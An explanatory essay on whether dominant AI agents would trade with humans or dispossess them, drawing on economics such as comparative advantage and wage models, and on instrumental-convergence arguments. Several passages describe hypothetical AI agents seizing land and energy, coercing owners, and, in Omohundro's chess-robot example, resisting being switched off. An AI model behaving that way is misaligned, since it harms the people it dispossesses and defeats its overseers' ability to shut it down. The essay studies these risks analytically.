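# Would powerful AI agents trade with humans or dispossess them?

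## What does it mean for AI agents to trade with humans or dispossess them?

AI agents are computer programs that pursue a goal over many steps and choose their own actions. If these agents came to produce more than people do and could also overpower them, they might keep buying what people have to sell. They might instead take it, or use so much land and energy that too little remained for anyone else. Economists, philosophers, legal scholars and AI safety researchers disagree about which to expect.

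A hypothetical town of ten thousand people has a zinc mine, some farmland and a hydroelectric dam. A group of AI agents wants the zinc for machinery, the land for data centers and the electricity for its chips. ("Wants" here means only that the agents reliably act to get these things.) Together, the agents can out-produce humans and could overpower them, which makes the agents a *dominant group*.

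AI agents that want a mine could offer its owners a price. The exchange is a *trade* if each side can refuse and keep what it has. A contract that the owners sign because the agents would otherwise cut off the town's power is not a trade in this sense, even if the signing is orderly.

The agents could also seize the mine, force its sale for a token sum, or tax away a share of the zinc every year. Each of these is *expropriation*, which means deliberately taking what another party holds without its free consent or fair payment. A tax would leave the town working and fed, so the residents would be much better off than under seizure, but they still could not decline it.

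In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) considers nearly the same situation. An AI system far more able than any human seeks to make as many paperclips as possible and needs zinc, which humans own. It can buy the zinc at the market price or steal it. The system gains most from unpunished theft, because it gets the zinc for free, less from buying, and least from theft punished by fines or a cut in electricity. It therefore buys the zinc if humans can credibly punish theft, whether or not it has any goodwill toward them.

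In a 1922 passage reproduced in Liberty Fund's *Franz Oppenheimer argues that there are two fundamentally opposed ways*, Oppenheimer divided all acquisition of wealth into work and exchange on one side and robbery on the other. Some of what could happen to the town fits neither category. Suppose the agents outbid the households for the dam's electricity. The dam's owner sells willingly, and the households, who never owned the dam, lose their heating. Or the data centers might pollute the river. These losses are *displacement*, in which people lose land, income or living conditions as an unintended side effect of what others do. The same purchase can be a voluntary trade with the dam's owner and still displace the households.

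Or the agents could leave the town alone, perhaps because they have found cheaper zinc elsewhere.

### What the choice depends on

Suppose the agents can smelt a ton of zinc with half the electricity and labor that the town's smelter uses. Economists call this an *absolute advantage*, which means producing something with fewer inputs than another party needs. Whether the agents would still find it worth hiring the townspeople depends instead on comparative advantage, which belongs to whoever gives up less of other goods to produce something.

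The *opportunity cost* of a resource is the value of its best alternative use. If a megawatt-hour would earn $400 running chips, then using it to heat houses has an opportunity cost of $400, regardless of what the households pay for it. Electricity has an opportunity cost because it is a *rival resource*, like land or metal, which means that one party's use of it prevents others from using it. A mathematical proof is not a rival resource, since any number of people and programs can use it at once. *Subsistence cost* is the resources a human needs to stay alive, mainly food, water and warmth, and the land and energy used to provide them.

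A party's *outside option* is what it gets if the two sides make no deal. Mine owners who can refuse an offer and keep mining have a good outside option. If the agents would seize the mine after a refusal, the owners would be left with almost nothing, so they will accept almost any price.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) presents a mathematical model of bargaining. Bargaining guarantees each party only its outside option, which is what it would have if talks failed, and this may be less than it had before the two sides met. In the model, humans who had a payoff of *b* before AI fall back on (1 − δ)*b* if bargaining fails, where δ is the fraction they lose. When δ is above zero, both sides can accept a deal peacefully and the humans can still end up poorer than if the AI had never existed. War raises δ, but so do agents that can outbid humans for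 land and energy, because they reduce what humans have left if talks fail, so the absence of violence is weak evidence that humans have done well.

### Why agents with different goals would want the same resources

The usual argument that AI agents would want resources such as a town's zinc goes back to a talk that the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave in March 2008. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), the published transcript, describes a robot built to play chess. The robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so if it is capable enough, it resists being switched off. It also seeks space, time, energy and matter, because more of them would help it pursue almost any goal, and its goal gives no weight to harm to others. Omohundro compared its behavior to that of "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

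The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His *instrumental convergence* thesis is that some intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. For example, an agent that counts the grains of sand on a beach and an agent that calculates digits of pi have no purpose in common, but both can use more computers, which require metal, land and power.

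Goals like these are *insatiable*, meaning that more resources always serve them better. Bostrom argued that even a modest goal can have a similar effect. An agent that has to make 32 paperclips could make them, then use further resources to check the count repeatedly. Each check adds less than the one before, but the agent has no reason to stop as long as it gives up nothing to get resources and has no better use for them. Bostrom noted that agents with no easy way to acquire resources, or with rivals of similar strength, may find that getting more isn't worth the effort.

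*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) turns the argument into a small mathematical model. It divides the world into regions and defines the agent's total utility as the sum of the values the agent places on each region's final state. Suppose the agent is indifferent to what happens in a region that contains a town. It may still act there to gain resources for use elsewhere. The paper uses the term "cheap lunch" for a course of action that returns every resource it uses and yields something extra, as solar panels eventually generate more energy than was used to make them. An agent can always add a cheap lunch to its plans without loss, provided those plans leave it enough resources to begin, and it gains whenever the surplus makes a better action possible in another region. The agent's indifference therefore doesn't protect the town, and the agent will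 trade with the people there only while trade brings in more than taking their resources would.

How far this applies to a real town depends on how easily the agent could take what the town has. If the town can sue, fight back or sabotage its own mine, the agent may lose more than it gains by taking.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad objects to an earlier step. He argues that even if power is useful for many goals, it does not follow that many agents will pursue it. Nor does it follow from either claim that they will pursue it so far as to disempower humanity permanently. Money is useful to nearly everyone, but most people would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people, fairness and the law. Thorstad suggests that language models already show something similar. When asked to imagine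 itself as a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, OpenAI's GPT-4o refused to consider giving everyone tumors for research. A reply in a chat window is weak evidence about what an agent would do with real means and a long task, but the logical point does not depend on it. The usefulness of zinc gives an agent a reason to want it, but does not determine what the agent would do to the people who own it.

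Other philosophers have tested the thesis by asking what follows if an agent's goals are drawn at random. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that such an agent would be biased toward choices that leave less to chance and toward keeping its present desires. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds "an element of truth" in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but proves that not every set of options can be ranked by power. Whether the mine or the dam would give an agent more power may depend on the agent's goals. The prediction that agents will seek power is more definite for those with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. A dominant group is close to that description, so the argument from usefulness is strongest in the case that matters here. Thorstad's question about what else the agents care about remains open.

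### Work, ownership and survival

Writers on the subject often treat three questions as one: whether human work is worth buying, whether AI agents would respect human ownership, and whether humans would keep enough to live on.

A pensioner who owns a house and some shares in a mine sells no labor, so her income doesn't depend on whether AI agents have a use for human workers. She does depend on the agents honoring her title to the house and shares. Her neighbor, a tenant farmer, works every day and owns no land. The agents could respect everyone's property rights and still ruin him by offering his landlord more for the field than any crop would earn.

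Having a job or property doesn't guarantee survival. Suppose a worker earns $20 a day, and agents bidding for farmland raise the price of a day's food from $5 to $25. Even if nobody touches the worker's savings, the worker won't be able to buy enough food once the savings run out. Conversely, the townspeople could survive losing their jobs and property if the agents seized the mine and hired nobody but left each household a field and a share of the electricity.

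Separating the questions also shows when optimists are making different claims. Mohseni cites the economics writer Noah Smith, who argues that most people may keep well-paid jobs even if AI is better at every task, and the economist Robin Hanson, who argues that humans could live on retirement income from what they own under a law that all parties accept. Hanson's argument, unlike Smith's, could hold even if no human ever worked again.

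### What AI agents can do in late 2026, and what they need from people

AI agents are already strong at digital work whose results a computer can check. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its latest measurements in November as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Describing the update in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that the best models finish tasks that take a human expert about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Agents are weaker at work that requires judgment. When METR had models design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Everyday work is also harder for agents than benchmarks are.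 In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that, at an 80% success rate, the task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times those of the tasks AI completes inside OpenAI and 41 times those inside Google.

In the physical world, the agents still depend on people for chips, power and buildings. *Millennials waiting on starter homes got more bad news Friday* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that in states where data center construction is booming, pay for skilled trades is rising faster in data center construction than in homebuilding. *AI data center boom fueling a construction worker crunch* (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026) adds that the competition for workers raises costs for homes and businesses. Human labor is clearly worth buying here, and electricians gain at homebuyers' expense, but the bidders on both sides are human. AI agents also lack the legal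 standing to own a mine or sign a contract in their own name, which is why the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein have proposed giving them those rights.

Mohseni defines an AI population's *independence* as the fraction of its full output that it could produce without any human contribution, on a scale from 0 to 1. Over any long period it is now close to 0, since power plants and chip factories would stop without their staff. How soon that might change is sharply disputed. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, describes an AI population that could survive and grow indefinitely without humans, and considers it plausible within five to ten years. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra put the chance at better than even within ten years. Lee put it below 10% within twenty years, with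 a median guess of fifty years and some chance that it never happens.

Much of their disagreement is about robots. Cotra thinks that humanoid robots mainly lack good enough software, which is improving fast. Lee doubts that the hardware is good enough, because robot hands lack a human's sense of touch and robot joints need repair after days of use. Lee also points to knowledge that nobody has written down, arguing that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies have a strong incentive to train AI on that knowledge, because chip production is a bottleneck and automating it would be profitable.

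### What the debate assumes

No dominant group of AI agents exists, so arguments about how one would behave rest on assumptions about future systems. One assumption is that AI agents will have lasting goals of their own, beyond the task a user has just set. Another is that very many agents, built by rival companies, could act together. A third is that an advantage in writing software will extend to mining zinc and growing food. Thompson assumes for the sake of argument that the AI gives no weight to human welfare, seeks resources and is stronger than humans, to see whether catastrophe follows even then.

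Mohseni is unusually explicit about the bargaining model's assumptions. The model assumes that as AI becomes more capable, its independence and bargaining power grow, humans stand to lose more if bargaining fails, and the losses humans can inflict in return shrink relative to what the AI can produce. One of the model's stronger conclusions is that people would stay as well off as before only if the AI's goals matched human interests almost perfectly. That conclusion also requires the AI's goals to be insatiable, and Mohseni accepts that they might not be. If AI systems instead remain tools with no goals of their own, the town can still bargain over its zinc and its dam with the people who control the AI.

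## What does comparative advantage show about trade between unequal parties?

AI agents might gain by buying goods from humans even if they could make those goods with less effort themselves. The economist David Ricardo used this reasoning in 1817 to explain why countries trade. In his example, which the forum post *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* revisits, England needs 220 hours of work to make one unit of cloth and one of wine, while Portugal needs 170. Portugal makes both goods with less labor, yet both countries can have more cloth and wine if they trade.

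### Hot dogs and buns

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) illustrates comparative advantage with two imaginary countries. Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, accepts the arithmetic but doubts that it will protect humans.

Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania is slower at both and needs 10 hours for either batch. Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Working alone, Freedonia spends 18 hours on hot dogs and 8 on buns, for a total of 26 hours. Sylvania spends 30 hours on hot dogs and 20 on buns, for a total of 50.

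Trade helps because the two countries give up different amounts to make one hot dog. Freedonia takes 0.6 hours to make one, in which it could have made 2.25 buns. Sylvania takes an hour, in which it could have made only 1.5 buns. Sylvania gives up fewer buns, so it has the comparative advantage in hot dogs even though it makes them more slowly. Freedonia has the comparative advantage in buns.

Now Freedonia offers Sylvania 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Freedonia spends 8 hours making the extra buns and saves the 9 hours it would have spent making those hot dogs. Sylvania spends 15 hours making the extra hot dogs and saves the 20 hours it would have spent making those buns.

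| | Hours alone | Hours with trade | Hot dogs made with trade | Buns made with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 26 | 25 | 15 | 60 |
| Sylvania | 50 | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| Both | 76 | 70 | 60 | 60 |

The six hours saved come entirely from moving work between the countries, since neither country has become faster at making either good. Moving production of 15 hot dogs to Sylvania, the slower producer, adds 6 hours to the total, but moving production of 30 buns to Freedonia removes 12. If Sylvania took exactly twice as long as Freedonia to make both goods, a hot dog would take as long to make as 2.25 buns in either country, and trade would save no time.

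### What the theorem assumes

The six hours are a gain over working alone, so they count as a benefit to Sylvania only if it is free to work alone. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* illustrates this with a dictator of England who conquers Portugal instead of trading with it. The dictator should still have each country make whatever it makes at the lower opportunity cost, so the division of labor remains efficient. But whether this is good for the Portuguese now depends on what the dictator wants, because their alternative to the deal is death rather than self-sufficiency, as it was in Ricardo's example.

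The same could happen to Sylvania. Freedonia could conquer it, make it produce the same 45 hot dogs, and send back 30 buns, or five, or none. Trade saves Freedonia one hour, but Freedonia would save all 26 hours if it could force Sylvania to hand over 30 hot dogs and 30 buns for nothing. Ricardo's result compares trade only with isolation, not with theft.

The example also gives Sylvania 50 hours of labor whatever happens. Yudkowsky calls this an oversimplification because it assumes that everyone's labor "just ontologically goes on existing". Real workers need food and land, and they can have a comparative advantage but still earn less than they need to survive.

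Another assumption is that Freedonia has a fixed number of workers. Trade saves it one hour of labor, which matters if labor is scarce. If Freedonia could copy its workers for almost nothing, saving an hour of labor through trade would be worth almost nothing to it.

Finally, the example leaves out the time spent haggling, shipping the buns and checking the hot dogs. If these tasks took Freedonia more than an hour, it would do better not trading at that exchange rate.

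### Would limited computing power leave work for humans?

*Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Smith, 2024) is the best-known application of Ricardo's idea to AI. Smith grants that AI may become better than humans at every task. He compares it to a venture capitalist, Marc, who types faster than his secretary but hires the secretary anyway, because he can't make deals and type at the same time, and an hour of his time is worth more spent on deals.

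For AI, the equivalent of Marc's time is computing power, or compute, which human brains do not use. In Smith's example, a gigaflop of compute (a unit of processing speed) can do $1,000 worth of doctoring or $2,000 worth of electrical engineering in an hour, while a human doctor does $200 worth of doctoring. With one gigaflop and one doctor available, they produce the most, $2,200 an hour, when the AI does the engineering and the human treats the patient. Using the AI as a doctor would mean losing $2,000 of engineering to gain $1,000 of medicine. The human therefore keeps the job despite producing a fifth as much per hour as the AI would. Smith expects such jobs to pay well, because a society made very rich by AI could easily afford $300 haircuts.

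Smith makes an exception for competition over energy, which humans and AI both need, whereas compute is a limit specific to AI. If the owners of AI can turn more energy into more compute, they may bid up the price of energy until people can't afford fuel or food. He compares this to the Colorado River, where agribusiness takes most of the water and households sometimes run short. Smith thinks that governments would probably prevent the worst outcomes, and that chip production has bottlenecks besides energy. For example, the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, even though energy prices have changed little.

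Steve Newman, a technology blogger, discussed this point with Smith by email and published the exchange as *Conversation with Noah Smith* (2024). Newman asked why anyone who cared only about output would leave the supply of chips fixed. The farmland that feeds people could hold solar panels, and the electricity that lights their homes could help build chip factories. Newman added that if the newest kind of factory became too expensive, the economy could keep building the previous kind, and Smith agreed. Smith also accepted Newman's summary that plentiful human work requires either a natural limit on making more AIs or an imposed one, such as a cap on the energy that data centers use. With no limit and no sharing of wealth, many people could become destitute, although Smith added that this would happen only if AI replaced human skills of every kind.

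Smith put this condition at the top of the essay when he reposted it in 2026. He wrote that AI taking every job is less of a danger than AI using up the land and energy people need, and he called for laws to prevent the latter.

Smith's reply to readers who expect compute to become cheap is that more AI makes society richer, which raises demand for AI's best uses. The opportunity cost of using AI for lesser tasks therefore keeps rising. This is a good reason to think the opportunity cost will not fall to zero, but it could still fall too low to support a human's wage. In Smith's example, a gigaflop does as much doctoring as five humans, so a clinic will never pay a human doctor more than a fifth of the price of a gigaflop. At $2,000 per gigaflop, that ceiling is $400 and the human can earn the full $200. If new chip factories brought the price down to $100, the ceiling would be $20.

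In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo derives the general rule. He models an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning that compute can do every kind of work, and lets the supply of compute grow without limit. When humans and AI do the same work, the wage settles at A × C, where A is the output that one more unit of compute would yield and C is the compute needed to replicate the worker's most demanding task. Other work is left to humans because it isn't worth automating, but it pays less than A × C.

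In this model, AI ends up doing every kind of work that growth depends on, alongside any humans who still do it. Humans and AI do not divide the essential tasks as Ricardo's countries might, because if AI made only buns and humans made only hot dogs, the economy would have ever more buns and the same number of hot dogs. Labor's share of income falls toward zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second, that all the world's computers can perform about 10²¹, and that 10⁵⁴ might be possible in the long run.

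Workers' share of income could shrink toward zero without making them poor, though. Restrepo proves that total wages would be at least as high as they were before AGI, although workers in some occupations may lose. If wages fell below the old level, a group of workers could move to a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. This is the strongest form of the optimistic case because it holds even if AI workers can be copied without limit.

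The proof relies on the same freedom to withdraw that Sylvania needed. It also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. Restrepo acknowledges that if production needs another finite resource, people in the zone must compete with the AGI economy for it. He thinks the damage would be limited, partly because AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and partly because humans would collect income from any land they own. The second reason assumes they would keep that land.

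### The cost of dealing with slower partners

People who expect AI to ignore or crush humans sometimes note that humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, argues in *We don't trade with ants* (2023) that they draw the wrong lesson. She points out that ants could do plenty of work that people would pay for, such as cleaning the inside of pipes, chasing other insects off crops and mending cracks in places too small for a hand.

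Grace also estimates what hiring ants to clean would cost. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a million ants eat 2 kilograms, or roughly $3 worth of sugar. Drawing them away from foraging might take a little more, so she puts the wage at $5 a day for the whole colony. A colony of meat ants can strip a 1.5-kilogram animal in about three weeks, or about 70 grams a day, which Grace guesses is more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. Human cleaners charge about $35 an hour, so the ants would be much cheaper. But nobody can tell them what to clean or that they will be paid in sugar, and they may be unable to remember an agreement for even five minutes.

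AI agents can talk to people, so this obstacle would not stop them from trading with humans. Grace concedes that the analogy is less comforting in another way, because ants can do things that people can't, whereas AI may eventually do everything that people do. She replies that this need not happen as soon as AI becomes very powerful, so humans might remain useful in many niches for a while.

Some of the deals Grace has in mind are not trades in the sense used here. She suggests that people would gain just from being able to tell ants to leave the house or die. The ants would also be better off than if they were poisoned, but they could not refuse and keep their nest. Similarly, humans who could understand an eviction order from AI agents would be better off than ants are now, because they could leave instead of being killed.

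Even if AIs and humans can talk to each other, doing so takes time. Newman notes in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI* that an AI could finish many jobs in less time than it would take to explain them to a person. Finding the person and agreeing on a price would take longer still. A human might also waste valuable materials that an AI would use well. One commenter replied that AI's time would be so valuable that hiring people would still be cheaper, but the AI would also have to spend some of that valuable time explaining, waiting and checking.

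Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* describes a division of labor in radiology in which algorithms read chest X-rays while radiologists talk to patients and judge which abnormalities need treatment. But *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) shows that a firm can do better by ignoring comparative advantage when every switch between human and AI needs a check.

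In their example, a job has three steps, and the firm compares ways of doing each step by how much of its workers' time they take. When each step is considered separately, the first two take less time if a human does them, at 25 and 6 units. The third takes less if AI does it. Checking the AI's work takes 4 units and the AI succeeds nine times in ten, so the expected time is 4 ÷ 0.9, or about 4.4 units. Dividing the steps this way takes 35.4 units in total.

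The firm could instead let AI do all three steps and have a person check only the final result. AI's chances of success on the three steps are 0.95, 0.3 and 0.9, so the whole chain works about 26% of the time. The firm needs 3.9 attempts on average, and each costs 4, so the average total cost is 15.6. The firm gives AI the middle step even though AI fails at it 70% of the time and a human is better at it.

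Data on AI use fit this account. Demirer and colleagues find that the steps AI performs are adjacent far more often than chance would predict, both in business processes that practitioners put in order and in occupations whose tasks a language model ordered. The account shows that people can lose a task even if they are relatively good at it, but not that AI agents would have no use for humans, because people still do the checking.

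### Does the history of wages support the optimists?

In *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* (2025), the blogger Maxwell Tabarrok notes that workers have received 50 to 60% of total output for at least 200 years, even though machines took over almost everything that people did in 1800. Tabarrok gives several reasons. Automation makes goods cheaper, so people have money left to spend on other things. It also encourages investment in equipment that makes the remaining workers more productive, and it creates new tasks. For instance, the printing press took over the most laborious part of an author's work, and the number of authors rose sharply.

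Tabarrok answers the objection that AGI would compete with people at everything by arguing that low-skilled workers already face such competition. Over three centuries, population growth, cities and better communications brought tens or hundreds of millions of people into each worker's labor market, many of them better at every task, yet the incomes of low-skilled workers rose. A highly skilled person who works on an assembly line can't teach at a university at the same time, and Tabarrok expects AIs to face constraints of their own.

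The comparison is imperfect because the new competitors in that history were people, who take about twenty years to raise and spend their wages on things other people make. A program can be running on a second chip within minutes, and it doesn't need personal services such as haircuts. Commenters on Tabarrok's post objected that AI labor could make human labor worthless without being free, as long as it was easy to scale up and cost less than keeping a person alive.

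A month later, Tabarrok revised his explanation. In *What About The Horses?* (2025), he writes that comparative advantage "isn't the main part of this story" and that wages rose mainly because technology and capital grew faster than the workforce.

Tabarrok's new argument is that humans and AIs are not perfect substitutes. They would be if an AI could replace the same number of people in every job, as when Sylvania is exactly twice as slow at everything. But an AI that replaces 1,000 programmers and only two economists leaves people something to specialize in. The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily employers can swap one kind of worker for another. It is infinite for perfect substitutes and just under 2 between high-skilled and low-skilled humans. Tabarrok infers that AIs, which differ from people far more than people differ from each other, won't be perfect substitutes either.

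Tabarrok cautions that although more AI labor would raise the amount each human can produce, the price of those goods might fall even faster. His case that higher output would lead to higher wages relies on better technology, more capital, and spending by the humans who own the AIs, who will want restaurant meals and health care. He calls the argument plausible but "not a mathematical deduction", and says it would be in doubt if fairly expensive robots with human-like intelligence replaced many workers without adding much to growth.

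Whether AI agents would trade with people or dispossess them depends most on how the income from AI is spent. Tabarrok and Smith both assume that people receive this income, though Smith worries that AI could gain ownership of its own means of production. Agents that kept the income might spend it on chips, metal and power plants, and spend very little on things people are relatively good at making.

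### Who gets the gain

Freedonia and Sylvania traded at two buns per hot dog, but any price from 1.5 to 2.25 buns would leave neither worse off than before they traded. At 1.5, Freedonia gets the whole gain, saving four hours. At 2.25, Sylvania gets it, saving six hours and forty minutes. Ricardo's arithmetic gives this range but doesn't determine the price within it. *On comparative advantage and AGI* makes the same point about wages, saying that comparative advantage shows who should do which task to maximize output, "not what anyone gets paid".

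Competition among buyers would help the weaker side. If many Freedonian firms wanted Sylvania's hot dogs, they would bid the price up toward 2.25 buns, because at any lower price each firm could save time by buying more. A single Freedonian buyer could hold the price close to 1.5 buns. AI agents that compete with one another for the townspeople's work would therefore pay more for it than a dominant group that bargained as a single buyer.

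The theorem shows that the agents and the town's residents can produce more by dividing the work than by working apart, provided their opportunity costs differ and transaction costs are low. This would still be true if the miners earned a cent an hour, or if the agents had already seized the mine.

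## Can human work pay for the land, energy and matter that humans use?

In Ricardo's example, both countries keep their workers whether or not they trade. But AI agents could find other uses for the energy and land that keep human workers alive, and those resources may be worth more to the agents than the humans' work. Smith made an exception for energy, but the same problem arises with any rival resource that humans need.

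The forum post *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* illustrates this with energy alone. A person needs 10,000 joules to make a hamburger and 10,000 to make a cat video. An AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes one video and swaps it for two hamburgers, the person gets the hamburgers for 10,000 joules instead of 20,000, and the AI gets the video for 10 joules instead of 20. Both gain, as Ricardo's argument predicts. But the AI saves only 10 joules by trading, and it could have made 500 videos with the 10,000 joules the person used.

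An AI that values videos might therefore try to take the person's energy even if it would probably fail. In the post's example, a person can make a hundred videos on the last day of the universe, and the AI would accept odds of one in fifty thousand. That figure is right only if the AI loses no more than one video when it fails. If failure also ended the trade, the AI would lose the 1,000 joules it saves by trading that day. Success would gain it a million joules, so it would need about a one in a thousand chance of success, which is still very low. Trade therefore does little to make people's property secure, though it gives the AI a reason to deal with those whose property already is.

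### A plot that feeds one person

Suppose a plot of land grows just enough food to keep one woman alive. Her work is worth 30 a year to the AI agents, but they could make 100 a year by covering the plot with solar panels. If the agents controlled the plot, they would lose 70 a year by using it to feed her. They could use comparative advantage to choose her job, but not to decide whether to feed her.

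What happens to the woman depends on who owns the plot. If she is a tenant, the agents can displace her by outbidding her, since they can offer her landlord up to 100 a year and she can offer at most the 30 she earns.

If she owns the plot and her title holds, the agents need her agreement to use it, and they would pay up to 100 a year in rent. If every plot rents for 100 and it still takes a whole plot to feed one person, the rent only just covers the land needed to grow her food, so she gains nothing by renting out her plot. But if the agents can grow the same food on a tenth of the land, that land costs her 10 and she has 90 left for everything else.

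The agents could also take the plot.

| What the agents do | What they gain in a year | What the owner gets |
|---|---|---|
| Hire her and leave the plot alone | 30 minus her wage | The plot and a wage of up to 30 |
| Rent the plot | 100 minus the rent | Up to 100 in rent |
| Take the plot | 100 minus the cost of taking it | Nothing |

If a woman owns a plot of land worth 100 a year to the agents and rents it to them for 90, they gain 10 a year. They would do better by taking the plot if that cost them less than 90 a year. If the plot were worth only 5 a year to them, they could gain at most 5 a year by taking it. A more valuable plot could therefore make its owner richer, but it would also give the agents more to gain by dispossessing her.

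Her work could still be worth more to the agents than the land that feeds her if she needed less of it. Suppose better farming could feed her from a fifth of the plot. The agents could then put panels on the rest, which would yield 80, and her work would add 30. The total of 110 is more than the 100 they would make without her. They gain by feeding her as long as she needs less than 30% of the plot, because her work is worth 30% of what the whole plot can yield.

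### Wages when machines can do every job

Better AI could make the woman cheaper to feed, but it could also make her work less valuable. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models what would happen to wages. It divides all work into small tasks and ranks them by how much computing each takes to automate. As computing improves, machines can take over harder tasks, while only people can do the rest. The tasks are complements, so doing more of one is worth little without more of the others.

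Automation raises wages by increasing output, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, but it also lowers them by crowding workers into fewer tasks. The second effect eventually outweighs the first. A worker earns more than a machine that does the same amount of work only while the automated share of tasks is below K / (K + L), where K is the amount of capital (machines, buildings and computers) and L is the amount of labor. With ten times as much capital as labor, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91% of tasks. In one such example, wages rise until machines can do roughly four-fifths of tasks and then fall by about 85%, even though 9% of tasks still require a person.

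Korinek and Suh simulate four futures:

| Scenario | Pace of automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year | They keep rising, as output grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do every task within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do every task within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
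| Bout of automation | A burst, after which some tasks always need people | They collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

In both AGI scenarios, workers end up earning the same as machines that do the same work. With the paper's parameter values, the wage falls from about 1.4 to 0.5. The direction of this change is more informative than its size. The economist Philip Trammell, in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, points out that the final wage depends on which features of today's economy the model holds fixed as machines become perfect substitutes for people. A different choice could produce almost any final wage, and Trammell reports that Korinek agreed there was no particular reason for the one used in the model.

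The simulations also assume that people can build more of everything except labor. When Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, and give it 10% of income, wages peak after about 10 years and then collapse, even under business as usual. After 25 years, workers earn no more than machines. Each new machine has less of the fixed resource to work with, so investors eventually stop adding machines. But automation continues, and without more capital to keep labor scarce, wages fall.

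### When the cost of a replacement is a good wage

In Restrepo's model too, the wage for work that AI also does settles at the value of the compute that could replace the worker. Competition among employers keeps the wage from falling much lower, because hiring a person frees that compute for other work. Benzell and Fradkin suggest in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* that Restrepo's paper could be viewed as formalizing the claim that superintelligent AIs would still trade with people because the AIs' time has other uses.

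This wage could be high. Trammell compares the arrival of robots to population growth and argues that wages need not change if capital grows in step with the number of workers, human or robotic. Wages fall if robots are cheap to build, but rise if a robot takes a lot of capital to build compared with the equipment that workers use, because most of the new wealth then goes into equipment that makes workers more productive.

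Trammell also disputes the common worry that nobody will pay a person a decent wage if a robot can do the job for a kilowatt-hour of electricity. He argues that if a kilowatt-hour can produce that much, it will sell for a high price, and a worker who saves one by doing the job will earn that price.

The reply works if wages are measured in goods in general, as they are in all of these models. But people need some goods more than others. A human body uses about 2.4 kilowatt-hours of food energy a day. Suppose a robot can do a day's work on one kilowatt-hour and has no other costs. The worker then earns the price of one kilowatt-hour a day, which isn't enough to buy 2.4. If the robot needed 50 kilowatt-hours, the same worker could buy about twenty times the energy in a day's food. A higher energy price changes neither result, because it raises the worker's wage and cost of living together.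 Whether the worker can live on the wage depends on whether the robot uses more of the scarce resource than the person does.

### Could wages fall below subsistence?

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, expects AI to need less energy than people do for the same work. People get tired and lose concentration, so an AI without these limits would do more work per unit of energy, even if its hardware were no more efficient than a brain.

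Barnett's main argument concerns land. He uses a standard formula for output:

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ, with a + b + c = 1

Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is the number of workers (including AIs), K is capital and W is land. Doubling workers, capital and land doubles output. But nobody can make more land, so if workers and capital both grow by a factor of *n*, the wage changes by a factor of *n* to the power of −*c*. With *c* at 0.1, a tenfold expansion cuts wages by about a fifth, and a millionfold expansion cuts them by about three quarters. A fourfold improvement in technology would offset the millionfold expansion.

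Scarce land alone would thus lower wages slowly, and Barnett thinks innovation by AIs could keep wages up for many years. He doubts innovation can continue forever, because productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once technology stops improving much, each additional AI lowers the wage.

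If all workers are human, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because people starve and labor becomes scarce again. AIs that can do the same work remove this floor, because their numbers can keep growing until the wage falls to what it costs to run an AI, which may be less than it costs to feed a person.

Wages could also fall much sooner if AIs multiply faster than the factories and railroads that make workers productive. Barnett puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These are personal guesses rather than results of the formula, and they also allow for regulation and for customers who prefer human workers.

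Trammell finds that, in simple models, full automation reliably lowers wages only if two conditions both hold. Machines must be nearly perfect substitutes for people, and doubling both labor and capital must produce less than double the output. Barnett's argument relies on much the same conditions, but Trammell gives less weight to the second for now, because owners of land and other natural resources receive only a small share of today's income. That share could rise if AI agents competed for land on a large scale.

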